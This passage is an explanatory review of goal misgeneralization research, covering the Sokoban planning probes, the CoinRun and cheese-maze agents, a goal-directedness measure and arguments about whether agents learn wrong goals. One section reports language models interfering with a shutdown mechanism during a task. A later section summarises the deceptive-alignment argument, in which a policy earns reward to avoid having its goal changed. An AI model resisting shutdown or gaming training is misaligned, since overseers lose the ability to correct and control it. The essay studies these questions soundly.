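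Both teams trained probes on the agent's memory to predict what will happen on each square. One probe predicts the direction in which a box will next leave the square, and another predicts the agent's movement over it. Each probe answers with one of the four directions or "never". Because "never" is correct for most squares, Bush and colleagues scored the probes with F1 instead of accuracy. F1 combines the share of predicted moves that are right with the share of actual moves that the probe finds, and a perfect probe scores 1.

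The table gives the scores for the four directions when the probe reads a 3-by-3 patch of squares. The comparison probe reads the same patch of the board itself.

| What the probe predicts | Reading the network's second layer | Reading the board |
|---|---|---|
| Where boxes will go | 0.93 to 0.94 | 0.40 to 0.42 |
| Where the agent will go | 0.86 to 0.87 | 0.33 to 0.35 |

A small patch of the board doesn't contain enough information to predict these moves, so the network must have computed them from the rest of the level. The network seems to store each piece of the plan at the matching square, because larger patches barely improved the probes that read it. On hard levels that a greedy player can't solve, a probe by Taufeeque and colleagues predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance.

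The predictions for all squares usually combine into connected paths from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these paths change from tick to tick. In one example, the agent's initial route would have blocked a corridor with a box, but within a few ticks the agent switched to a longer route that worked. In others, the agent planned to push two boxes to the same target, then changed the destination of one.

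They also built levels in which a wall appears after the agent starts playing. In all five published examples, the plan changed to a route around the wall. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in three of five examples. They suspect that the network marks some routes as finished and stops working on them. These few examples from handmade levels show that the agent can replan, but not how reliably.

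Another set of levels shows why waiting helps. A box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target straight away earns a reward but blocks the corridor. When the corridor was 2 squares long, the agent solved at least half of the levels without waiting. When it was 14 squares long, the agent needed three waiting steps to solve that many. This fits a plan that grows backwards from the far end and has to reach the entrance before the agent pushes the near box.

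### Editing the plan

Predictions alone don't show that the agent uses the plan. Bush and colleagues therefore made 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. They added the probe's "never" vector to the memory along the short route, and the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

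Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on 24,000 cases from the hard levels. They edited the network's memory at a single square and checked whether the box or the agent then moved in the chosen direction. Since some directions would ruin the level, they also computed a best-case score, which counts a case as a success if any of the three alternative directions works.

| What the researchers edited | Bush and colleagues: choice of route in prepared levels | Taufeeque and colleagues: one move in hard levels |
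|---|---|---|
| Planned box moves | 56.2% to 80.6%, depending on the layer (random vectors: 4.1% to 31.5%) | 49.3% on average, 82.5% in the best case |
| Planned agent moves | 90.1% to 98.8% (random vectors: 27.8% to 33.7%) | 7.1% on average, 20.7% in the best case |

The two studies roughly agree on box moves but differ greatly on the agent's own moves. In the prepared levels, both routes led to the same boxes, so the edit changed little that mattered. In a hard level, the agent's route depends on which box it must push next, and editing a single step leaves that box plan in place. If this is right, the box plan drives the agent, and its own path follows from that plan.

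Edits to the box plan seemed to work only when the new move would not lead to an obvious dead end. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced a poor plan on the agent and then stopped editing, it usually found a better plan and followed it. This kind of recovery distinguishes a goal from a habit. They caution that edits may also fail because changing one square contradicts what the network stores about the others.

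The agent also gives up a little reward for more time to improve its plan. Each step reduces its reward by 0.1, yet it sometimes walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box. Plans at the start of such a circle were worse than at comparable moments elsewhere (F1 of 51% against 68%) and then improved about 60% faster per step. Forcing the agent to wait six steps at the start of the level removed about 75% of the early circles.

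The two teams disagree about whether the agent searches, meaning that it generates several plans and chooses the one with the best predicted outcome. Bush and colleagues think it does, because it drops routes that won't work. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude with low confidence that it doesn't. They could not find any value that the network assigns to a plan, and the waiting time a level needs did not match the effort a standard search algorithm needs.

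Later work gives a mechanism that fits parts of both views. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found channels that each stand for a direction. A high value at a square means a box there will go that way. The network's filters extend these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and put negative values at obstacles. Local steps can therefore extend and reroute a path without the network listing and comparing complete plans.

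### What this says about wrong goals

The Sokoban agent plans towards the goal its reward specifies, so it is not a case of goal misgeneralization. None of these experiments separates the targets from a proxy the way moving the coin did in CoinRun. They show that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce a network with an internal plan. That makes it more plausible that some agent could plan towards a wrong target, but it is little evidence of whether the agents in the original cases do.

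The evidence of planning in Sokoban agents may not carry over to agents in games like CoinRun. An agent that doesn't look ahead does badly in Sokoban, while moving right and jumping solves most of a CoinRun level. The Sokoban network's memory also has the same layout as the board, which makes it well suited to drawing routes. Both teams found evidence of plans in a network without memory, so memory isn't necessary, but Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic game.

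The Sokoban agent also has skills that work far outside training. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the part of the network that chooses the moves with simple probes, so that it could handle boards of any size. It then solved 64 of 484 puzzles in which both sides of the board were longer than in training, some with more than four boxes. Skills that carry over like this make a wrong goal worrying, because a network that had learned to aim at the wrong squares could have pursued them just as skillfully.

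Bush and colleagues tested the network on levels with no agent, so it could not push anything. It still formed routes from boxes to targets, though in some cases it later lost them. They take this as evidence for a general planning procedure. The result also complicates the case for a goal, because it suggests that seeing boxes and targets is enough to start the procedure, much as seeing a key may be enough to attract the agent in keys and chests.

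Researchers could still use the method to study wrong goals directly. They could train a Sokoban agent with all its targets in the top right of the board, then put the targets elsewhere and read the agent's plan before its first move. If the planned routes ended at the new targets, the agent would have learned the intended objective. Complete, workable routes to the top right would be strong evidence of a wrong goal, while broken or missing routes would point to a capability failure. Taufeeque and colleagues give detecting goal misgeneralization as a reason for their work, but they did not train their agent with a misleading regularity like this one.

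### Putting a number on goal-directedness

The tests above each give a separate result, while MacDermott and colleagues sum up an agent's behaviour in one score, the advantage of goal-based predictions over random guesses. For a policy π, a candidate goal *U* and a choice between *n* actions at each step, the score is

MEG = max over β of E[ Σₜ ( log πᵦ(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. πᵦ is a model of an agent that pursues *U* with competence β. At β = 0 the agent acts at random, at high β it nearly always picks the best action, and at negative β it avoids the goal. For a single choice, πᵦ gives each action a probability proportional to e^(β × utility).

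For the mouse that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, suppose reaching the cheese has a utility of +1 and missing it −1. The model predicts a move towards the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)), which equals 0.8 when β = log 2, or about 0.69. This β gives the mouse its score of 0.19.

Now take a mouse that always goes right, whatever it sees. Its score depends on where the cheese tends to be:

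| Share of mazes with the cheese on the right | Score for the goal "get the cheese" | Score for the goal "be on the right" |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.69 |

In the middle row, the mouse that ignores the cheese gets the same score for the cheese goal as the mouse that follows it with occasional mistakes. Their scores differ only when the share changes, because the score of the mouse that follows the cheese stays at 0.19 and the other's does not. MacDermott and colleagues list this as a limitation, since their measure describes behaviour in one distribution of situations. Two nearly identical policies can also get very different scores if an early difference takes them to different places. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changes in behaviour under intervention might distinguish true goals from spurious ones, and cite the CoinRun team's paper,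 but leave this to future work.

In the last column, as in the straight corridor, habit alone can earn the maximum score. The score depends on which outcomes the researcher treats as possible targets. If actions count as outcomes, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as evidence relative to the chosen set of variables, and a low score may just mean that the researcher left out the right one.

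A theorem in the same paper makes cases like CoinRun harder to interpret. If an agent's choices can affect a target only through some intermediate variable, the agent scores at least as high for that variable as for the target. Suppose the coin always sits at the same place in a level, so that the agent's position alone determines whether it gets the coin. An agent that wants only the coin then scores at least as high for goals about position as for the coin. A high score for "reach the end" in the training levels therefore can't rule out that the agent cares about the coin.

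MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on a small grid with a cliff, where wind sometimes pushes the agent off course. The score fell as the agent chose more of its moves at random. It also fell when they made the goal region larger, even for an agent that played perfectly, because reaching an easy goal is weak evidence of pursuing it. The coins in CoinRun are an easy goal in this sense, since random rightward moves collected more than half of them. Computing the score requires running many policies in the environment as well as watching the agent, and the researchers warn that it may become intractable in larger environments.

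Later work has moved away from relying on a single score. Besides using probes, Arghal and colleagues made controlled changes to the language model's mazes. The model performed worse in harder mazes. Irrelevant objects that looked like goals affected its moves, but changes that kept the difficulty the same did not. A score based only on success would therefore mix the model's skill with its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard, who reject any objective measure, propose studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations with several interacting agents. That might explain where such behaviour comes from, but it wouldn't show what the mouse is heading for.

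### A language-model case

Researchers have also retested the claim that a goal explains some language models' behaviour. In an environment from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, some models had interfered with a mechanism that was about to shut them down before they finished a task. These models may be pursuing self-preservation, or they may treat the task as more important than an unclear instruction to allow the shutdown.

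In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same environment. When they stated explicitly in the prompt that complying with the shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting. A model that pursued its own survival regardless of instructions should have continued to resist. The result does not rule out a weaker tendency that clear instructions override.

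This was one model in one environment. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials, and finds large differences between models. There, too, behaviour depended on how strong and clear the instruction was. Models also obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

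### Which tests the game agents have had

Researchers have run very few of these tests on the original agents. In the table, "the mouse" means the 5 by 5 version, because they have studied the fixed-corner mouse much less.

| Test | CoinRun agent | The mouse | Sokoban agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays a cost for the target | Not in graded form. In one run it ignored a coin behind it | Yes, it takes detours for cheese, and fewer when the walk is longer | Yes, it spends steps to improve its plan |
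| Same trade-offs from different starting points | No | Only in an open room, where its pull towards the corner faded in the middle | No |
| New route when the usual one is blocked | No | No | Yes, in a few handmade levels |
| Internal plan that predicts and controls later moves | No | Partly. Edits to cheese-tracking channels redirect it, but no one has shown a stored route | Yes, most clearly for box moves |

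The mouse's best results concern the cheese. No test shows that it would take a longer way round to get to the corner.

Brown and Young, among other researchers, have measured thousands of choices between objects in mazes with coloured shapes, without controlling how far away each object was. In the keys and chests environment, the agent's detours for surplus keys are the only result relevant to any of the four tests.

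MacDermott and colleagues did not apply their measure to any of these agents, and the comparison of agents and devices covers only scripted paths in a grid. Running the missing behavioural tests on the CoinRun agent would require new levels but no retraining.

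## Which conclusions from the original cases survive

Writers on AI risk still cite the game experiments as cases in which an agent acquired the wrong objective. A recent example is *The Veto Variable* (2026), which concerns the incentive an AI system may have to prevent humans from overriding it. It argues that goal misgeneralization turns a goal about human welfare into one that carries this incentive. That step requires the agent to have actually acquired the new objective, because missing its target would not by itself create the incentive.

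### Three premises and two conclusions

The argument that people draw from the cases has three premises:

1. The training reward was correct.
2. In new levels the agent stayed competent but scored badly.
3. Pursuit of one other objective is the best description of its behaviour.

The first two premises imply that a correct reward doesn't determine how behaviour generalizes. The conclusion that training produces coherent wrong goals also requires the third.

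These conclusions need very different amounts of evidence. Let *V*(π, *e*) be the average reward that a policy π earns in levels of kind *e*, and let π₀ be a policy that pursues the intended objective. To show that the reward doesn't fix generalization, researchers need one trained policy π with

*V*(π, training) ≈ *V*(π₀, training) and *V*(π, new) < *V*(π₀, new)

An agent that runs past enough coins is such a policy. To show a coherent wrong goal, they need a different reward function *R′*. If *V′* is the average reward that *R′* would pay, the requirement is

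*V′*(π, *e*) ≈ the highest possible *V′* in *e*, for every *e* in a wide range

For any single kind of level, some reward function *R′* fits the agent's behavior, because one can define *R′* to reward whatever the agent did there. To claim that the agent learned a wrong goal is to claim that the same *R′* still fits when the levels change, so any new kind of level can refute the claim. "Reach the end wall" fit the CoinRun agent's behavior in ordinary levels and in levels with moved coins, but not in levels with a permeable wall.

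### How the premises hold up

No follow-up gives reason to doubt that the reward was correct in CoinRun, the cheese mazes, or keys and chests. The exception is the maze with coloured shapes, where Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the gem was wrong only if the intended goal was to reach a line.

But the same case gives some of the clearest evidence that reward doesn't determine how an agent generalizes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained agents that differed only in their random seeds, and the agents ended up with different preferences.

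The premise about competence is harder to keep separate from the premise about a single objective. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes goal misgeneralization as behaviour that competently advances a high-level goal other than the intended one. If competence means being good at pursuing that other goal, then calling the agent competent already assumes it had that goal. To avoid this, competence has to mean skills that can be observed whatever the agent's goal is, such as dodging saws or finding a way through a maze.

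The CoinRun agent has such skills. The evidence is less clear in other cases, because the mouse sometimes reaches neither the cheese nor the corner, and the agent in keys and chests sometimes gets stuck at its inventory display and leaves chests unopened.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* checks whether its trained policies pursued a proxy goal or broke down. The policies did well in levels where the proxy and the true goal agree, so they could play the game. In levels where the two goals differ, their proxy score rose where their true score fell, although the proxy was not used in training. A policy that had broken down would have scored badly on both. For keys and chests, the paper counts the keys that the mouse carries. The levels that distinguish the two goals have at most three reachable chests, so an average above three keys suggests that the mouse puts too much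 weight on keys.

This is good evidence of a competent failure but weaker evidence of a goal, since a habit of turning towards the corner could also earn a high proxy score.

The reanalyses do most of their damage to the premise about a single objective:

| Case | Was the reward correct? | Did the agent fail competently? | Does one other objective fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Yes | Yes | "Reach the end wall" doesn't. "Get as far right as possible" does, but so does a habit |
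| Cheese maze, fixed corner | Yes | Yes | "Go to the corner" fits, but researchers have run few tests |
| Cheese maze, 5 by 5 region | Yes | Mostly. Some runs reach neither target | Fixed values for cheese and corner don't. Nobody has tested the more elaborate rule that the team sketched |
| Coloured shapes | Only if someone wanted lines | Only if someone wanted lines | "Go to the yellow object" fails for many seeds |
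| Keys and chests | Yes | Partly. The agent sometimes gets stuck | No clear candidate |

The reanalyses don't prove that the agents lack goals. Mini and colleagues still thought that the 5 by 5 mouse has some goal involving the top right. Brown and Young's agents, which rank objects almost consistently, fit the premise of goal misgeneralization better than any of the original agents.

### Replies from defenders of the goal description

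Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a case where the agent acts capably in the new environment "yet appears to optimize a different reward". An agent that moves right out of habit appears to do so in most CoinRun levels, even if it isn't actually optimizing one, so the reanalyses don't contradict this definition.

The reply works for the informal definition. The formal definition also requires that goals predict the behaviour better than simple rules do, which the team checked only for scripted paths. In a footnote, they explain that by "goal" they mean optimizing behaviour, and their reasons for concern also depend on that stronger sense. They warn that a system that competently pursues a misaligned goal may seek power or deceive its operators because doing so would help it achieve that goal, but neither would help an agent that only presses right.

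Much of the correction in CoinRun came from Langosco and colleagues, who reported the case. They proposed the tall wall as a rival target and ran the permeable-wall test themselves. Even so, retellings such as the one in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* have kept the older description.

The team's standard, that some plausible proxy exists, is enough to show that reward doesn't determine how a model generalizes. Concluding that the model learned the wrong goal also requires showing that one proxy explains its behavior better than the alternatives, including explanations that don't involve objectives.

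Jacob Hilton, who had studied the CoinRun agent in *Understanding RL Vision*, took a firmer view. He commented on the post by jbkjr and Langosco that the agent is without doubt best described as trying to get to the end of the level and not the coin. This has held up well as a comparison between the end and the coin. But he wasn't comparing the end with a habit of moving right, and the permeable wall is evidence against the end being the agent's goal.

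**A patchwork can be as hard to predict as a wrong goal.** Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may learn several goals, only some of them aligned with human preferences. They expect these goals to interact in complex ways in new situations, much as conflicting drives do in people.

This reply is right about prediction, and a patchwork of heuristics may be even harder to predict than a single wrong goal. If we know that a mouse always wants the corner, we can predict where it will go in any maze. For the 5 by 5 mouse, predictions based on the best three distances are still wrong in more than one maze in six.

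Besides being hard to predict, a wrong goal is dangerous because an agent pursuing it can try another way when one fails. Suppose that some serious harm takes ten steps, each with an unfamiliar obstacle. An agent whose learned responses happen to fit an obstacle 80% of the time gets past all ten about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). An agent that tries other ways might get past each obstacle 98% of the time, and past all ten about 82% of the time. The two agents are nearly equally dangerous when a harm takes one step, but the difference grows with the number of steps, and the scenarios that worry people most involve many steps.

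**Ngo and colleagues' argument concerns future systems.** They define a policy as planning towards internally-represented goals if it consistently selects behaviours by predicting whether they will lead to outcomes the policy favours. They say they don't need a firm view on how far existing networks do this, and claim only that networks will do it much more over time. Because planning often uses limited data efficiently and matters in tasks where early steps affect much later ones, they expect developers to choose architectures that can plan, and training to push policies towards internal goals.

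Their example of such a policy is PlaNet, an agent that learns separate models of how the world changes and of how much reward each situation brings. It generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each leads, and scores the results with its reward model.

An agent that really has the wrong goal can do worse as it becomes more capable. A mouse built like PlaNet, with a reward model that overvalues the corner, would reach the corner in roughly 60% of mazes if it predicted its own route correctly 60% of the time. If better training raised this to 95%, it would miss the cheese more often because it would reach the corner more often. Ngo and colleagues conclude that methods which normally improve generalization may do harm in such cases. The CoinRun agent shows no sign of this. If Armstrong and colleagues are right that it does slightly better than random play because it is good at surviving,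 then more skill would bring it more coins.

In this reply, the general worry does not depend on the game agents. Ngo and colleagues attribute the game cases to spurious correlations on small-scale tasks, which they also call observational overfitting, and expect a wider range of training tasks to remove many such correlations. They think some would remain. Many real tasks require resources, for example, so training might keep reinforcing a goal of acquiring them. They also describe two other routes to wrong goals, neither of which depends on what the CoinRun agent learned. Supervisors might make the same mistake in assigning rewards across many tasks, or a policy might fix on the mechanism that delivers the reward.

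So the worry about wrong goals remains mostly intact if the single-objective premise fails, but the game cases then give it little support. Ngo and colleagues illustrate goal misgeneralization with keys and chests, the case where it is hardest to say what the goal was.

### Wrong goals or ordinary shortcuts

People who think the agents are bundles of responses to cues can draw the opposite conclusion. On their view, the cases provide little evidence about agents that plan around obstacles to reach an unwanted goal. The cases look more like shortcut learning, where a system relies on a feature that works in training but isn't the one its designers intended. One example is the medical classifier that relies on doctors' ink marks. In CoinRun, the corresponding feature is the rightward direction.

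A reader in the forum discussion of Shah and colleagues' examples went further and called them capability failures. The reader argued that one system fails, unsurprisingly, because its environment changes suddenly and it has no chance to learn, while another can keep learning and eventually does what its designers intended. The reader came away no more convinced that AI systems would rebel or deceive anyone.

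The reader is right that the examples don't show rebellion. But "capability failure" is a poor label for CoinRun, because the agent kept its skills and needed very little further training before it went back for coins. The claim that reward doesn't determine how an agent generalizes roughly predicts this failure, so it is no objection that the failure is unsurprising.

Langosco and colleagues accept that their agents resemble image classifiers and other systems that depend on unreliable features, and they describe both as competent in training and wrong outside it. They cite earlier work on shortcuts and underspecification, and say that underspecification makes goal misgeneralization unavoidable whenever the inductive biases don't match the intended behaviour.

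They give two reasons for treating their cases as a separate category. First, the consequences differ, since an agent can use its skills to reach very bad situations. Second, reinforcement learning lets researchers draw a formal line between capability, which roughly corresponds to understanding how the environment works, and a goal, which corresponds to the reward function. That line is hard to draw for classifiers, where people still argue over whether adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake, exploit a defect or a real but unwanted feature.

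The formal line is part of the mathematical description of the game, and it isn't obvious that the agents have anything matching it inside. PlaNet does, because it keeps its two models separate. The CoinRun policy turns a picture into an action in one pass. Its critic is the closest thing it has to a reward function, but doesn't choose the actions. When the 5 by 5 mouse doesn't go to distant cheese, we can't tell from the statistics whether it preferred the corner or couldn't find the route. So for these agents the line between a wrong goal and a missing skill is nearly as unclear as it is for classifiers.

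The first reason is better, at least in a weaker form. A classifier that uses the wrong cue produces one wrong label, but an agent that does so makes dozens of skilled moves and ends up in a particular wrong place, which may be worse than standing still. The category of agents that competently reach the wrong place is therefore useful even if every case in it turns out to be a shortcut.

The remedies don't distinguish wrong goals from shallow heuristics either. Placing 2% of the coins at random greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun. More varied data is the standard fix for shortcuts, but it would work just as well on a simple wrong goal that earns less reward in the new levels.

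### Would a larger agent pursue its goals more consistently?

The mouse's network has no memory, and it learned one simple task. In 2023, commenters on the statistical analysis that Peli Grietzer had drafted for the maze team discussed at length whether a more powerful agent would look more like it was consistently pursuing a single goal.

A critic thought the network was too weak for us to learn much from it about smarter agents. The critic expected that a large enough network would get the cheese more often, and perhaps improve suddenly, if it learned an explicit route-finding method such as Dijkstra's algorithm. The critic also predicted that, as performance improves, "this system finds cheese" would become a simpler and more accurate description than shard theory, and that the same would hold for AI systems in general up to human-level ability.

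Turner answered that search is very awkward to represent in a deep convolutional network, and he considered search basically ruled out without a considerable change of architecture. He also thought the network was strong enough for its task, and reported that his teammate Ulisse Mini had trained networks of the same design and found similar behaviour.

More importantly, Turner rejected the choice the critic offered. An agent can make decisions based on predicted consequences without optimizing the same objective in every situation. He thought that an agent made of shards could do this and that shards described GPT-4 and humans better than a single goal did, and he offered to bet on it.

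Later work on Sokoban is relevant to the point about architecture. The convolutional networks in that work do plan, but they do it by extending routes in small local steps, which seems unlike the textbook algorithms the critic had in mind.

The two then narrowed the dispute to an experiment. The critic proposed training DreamerV3, a general-purpose learning algorithm, on the same mazes. DreamerV3 trains an actor, a critic and a model of the world. The world model has a memory, and the actor bases its moves on the world model's internal state, although it does no explicit search when it plays. Both expected it to learn the training task faster. They differed on unfamiliar mazes, where the original network got the cheese in about 69% of the first batch of test games:

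| Outcome for DreamerV3 in test mazes | The critic | Turner |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the cheese in more than 90% | Would bet at even odds | Would be somewhat surprised |
| Gets the cheese in more than 99% | About 20% likely | Would be very surprised |

The critic offered a small bounty to anyone who would run it, but the exchange ended without a result. Turner also doubted that it would settle much about language models, which had improved largely through more data and parameters while using fairly standard learning algorithms.

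The critic also suggested an easier test, which was to train a mouse with cheese in the top-right and bottom-right regions and see whether it learns two location biases, learns a general pull to the right, or simply learns to find cheese. The critic expected the mouse to get the cheese in well over 69% of test mazes. Turner leaned towards expecting that when the mouse missed the cheese, it would end up far to the right, near either the top or the bottom.

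The critic correctly guessed from the original team's data that a mouse trained with a 15 by 15 region rarely misses the cheese. It gets the cheese in more than 95% of test mazes. The critic inferred that the findings about distances matter only when an agent often misses the cheese, and called this condition narrow and artificial.

That may be so, but the inference doesn't support the wrong-goal conclusion. If more varied training or a better algorithm produces a mouse that always finds the cheese, the patchwork of heuristics and the failure both disappear, and the mouse consistently pursues the right goal.

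The same difficulty affects the argument in *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, a forum post which claims that training can produce agents with one unified goal. In a simple environment, a calculator can solve the problem. In a more complex one, many heuristics together may approximate the training objective well enough. But if an agent trains in extremely varied environments and sometimes faces situations unlike any before, any set of heuristics will fail somewhere. Training should then favour an agent that works out what its objective requires in each new situation.

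One objection is that such an agent may still act, in each situation, on whatever local feature it has learned to associate with success, so it may not have one fixed goal. Even if the argument survives this objection, it favours a goal that earns reward in all those environments. A coherent wrong goal would fail in at least one of them, for the same reason as the heuristics.

Ngo and colleagues' answer is deceptive alignment. A policy that can detect that it is in training, and has a long-term goal of its own, could earn high reward in order to keep its trainers from changing that goal and to get deployed. Training would then reinforce almost any such goal, because they all lead to the same rewarded behaviour, so more varied training would not remove the wrong one. This requires a policy that can model its own situation and plan far ahead, and nothing suggests that any of the game agents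 could do either.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) offers some theory about when an agent needs the machinery for planning. It treats a world model as the agent's knowledge of how likely each action is to lead to each new situation. One proof constructs a myopic agent, which looks only one step ahead and whose best choice is the same whatever those probabilities are. The agent therefore doesn't need to learn them, and nobody could recover them from its choices. Agents that reach goals made of several sub-goals over many steps do need a world model.

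In the accompanying experiments, the researchers recovered a world model from each agent's policy and compared it with the true environment. The average error was proportional to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the depth of goals the agent had learned to handle, so the error fell by about half when agents could handle goals four times as deep.

This supports the expectation that more general agents will have to represent more about the world. They still may not have a single goal, since an agent that represents the world very well can have several competing drives. The theory also fits the game agents poorly, because each learned one task and can't be given a new goal.

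The dispute remains open, and the evidence comes from different agents in different games. A direct test would train agents of several sizes, with and without memory, on the same misleading pattern. Researchers could then check whether larger agents turn back halfway less often, and whether they consistently pursue the proxy or the intended goal.

### Cases that nobody has re-examined

Several well-known examples don't seem to have a published reanalysis, so the findings about CoinRun and the maze can't simply carry over to them.

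- **The partner-following agent** of Shah and colleagues. A direction habit or a location bias can't explain it, because the partner can lead it anywhere. "Follow the partner" may therefore hold up better as a single objective than most of the other descriptions. It may also be a simple response to the sight of the partner. One could test this by having the partner stop, or walk away from the spheres.
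- **The monster gridworld agent**, also from Shah and colleagues. In its training games, shields mattered far more than apples. Over a longer period it should turn to apples, but it goes on collecting shields. This resembles keys and chests, and a rule of approaching anything that looks like a shield might explain it. Nobody appears to have checked whether the agent would take a long detour for a shield or pass up a nearby apple.
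- **The language-model cases.** Gopher's needless question has an obvious rival explanation, since all ten worked examples in its prompt contained a question before the answer. InstructGPT was only ever a possible example.
- **The fixed-corner mouse and the original keys agent.** Turner tried the cheese vector on the mouse, and other researchers have trained new agents on keys and chests or on related games. Neither original agent has had the scrutiny that the 5 by 5 mouse received.

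These cases also differ in how naturally they arose. In a reply on the forum page *All of Maximilian Kaufmann's Comments + Replies*, Rohin Shah said that the partner-following agent and InstructGPT had needed no coaxing. For the monster gridworld, his team knew from the start which mechanism they wanted and had to adjust the set-up quite a bit to get relatively clean results. Shah was writing from memory and warned that some details were probably wrong. If he is right about the partner-following agent, it is the most natural of the game-like cases. Researchers have not yet tested what it learned.
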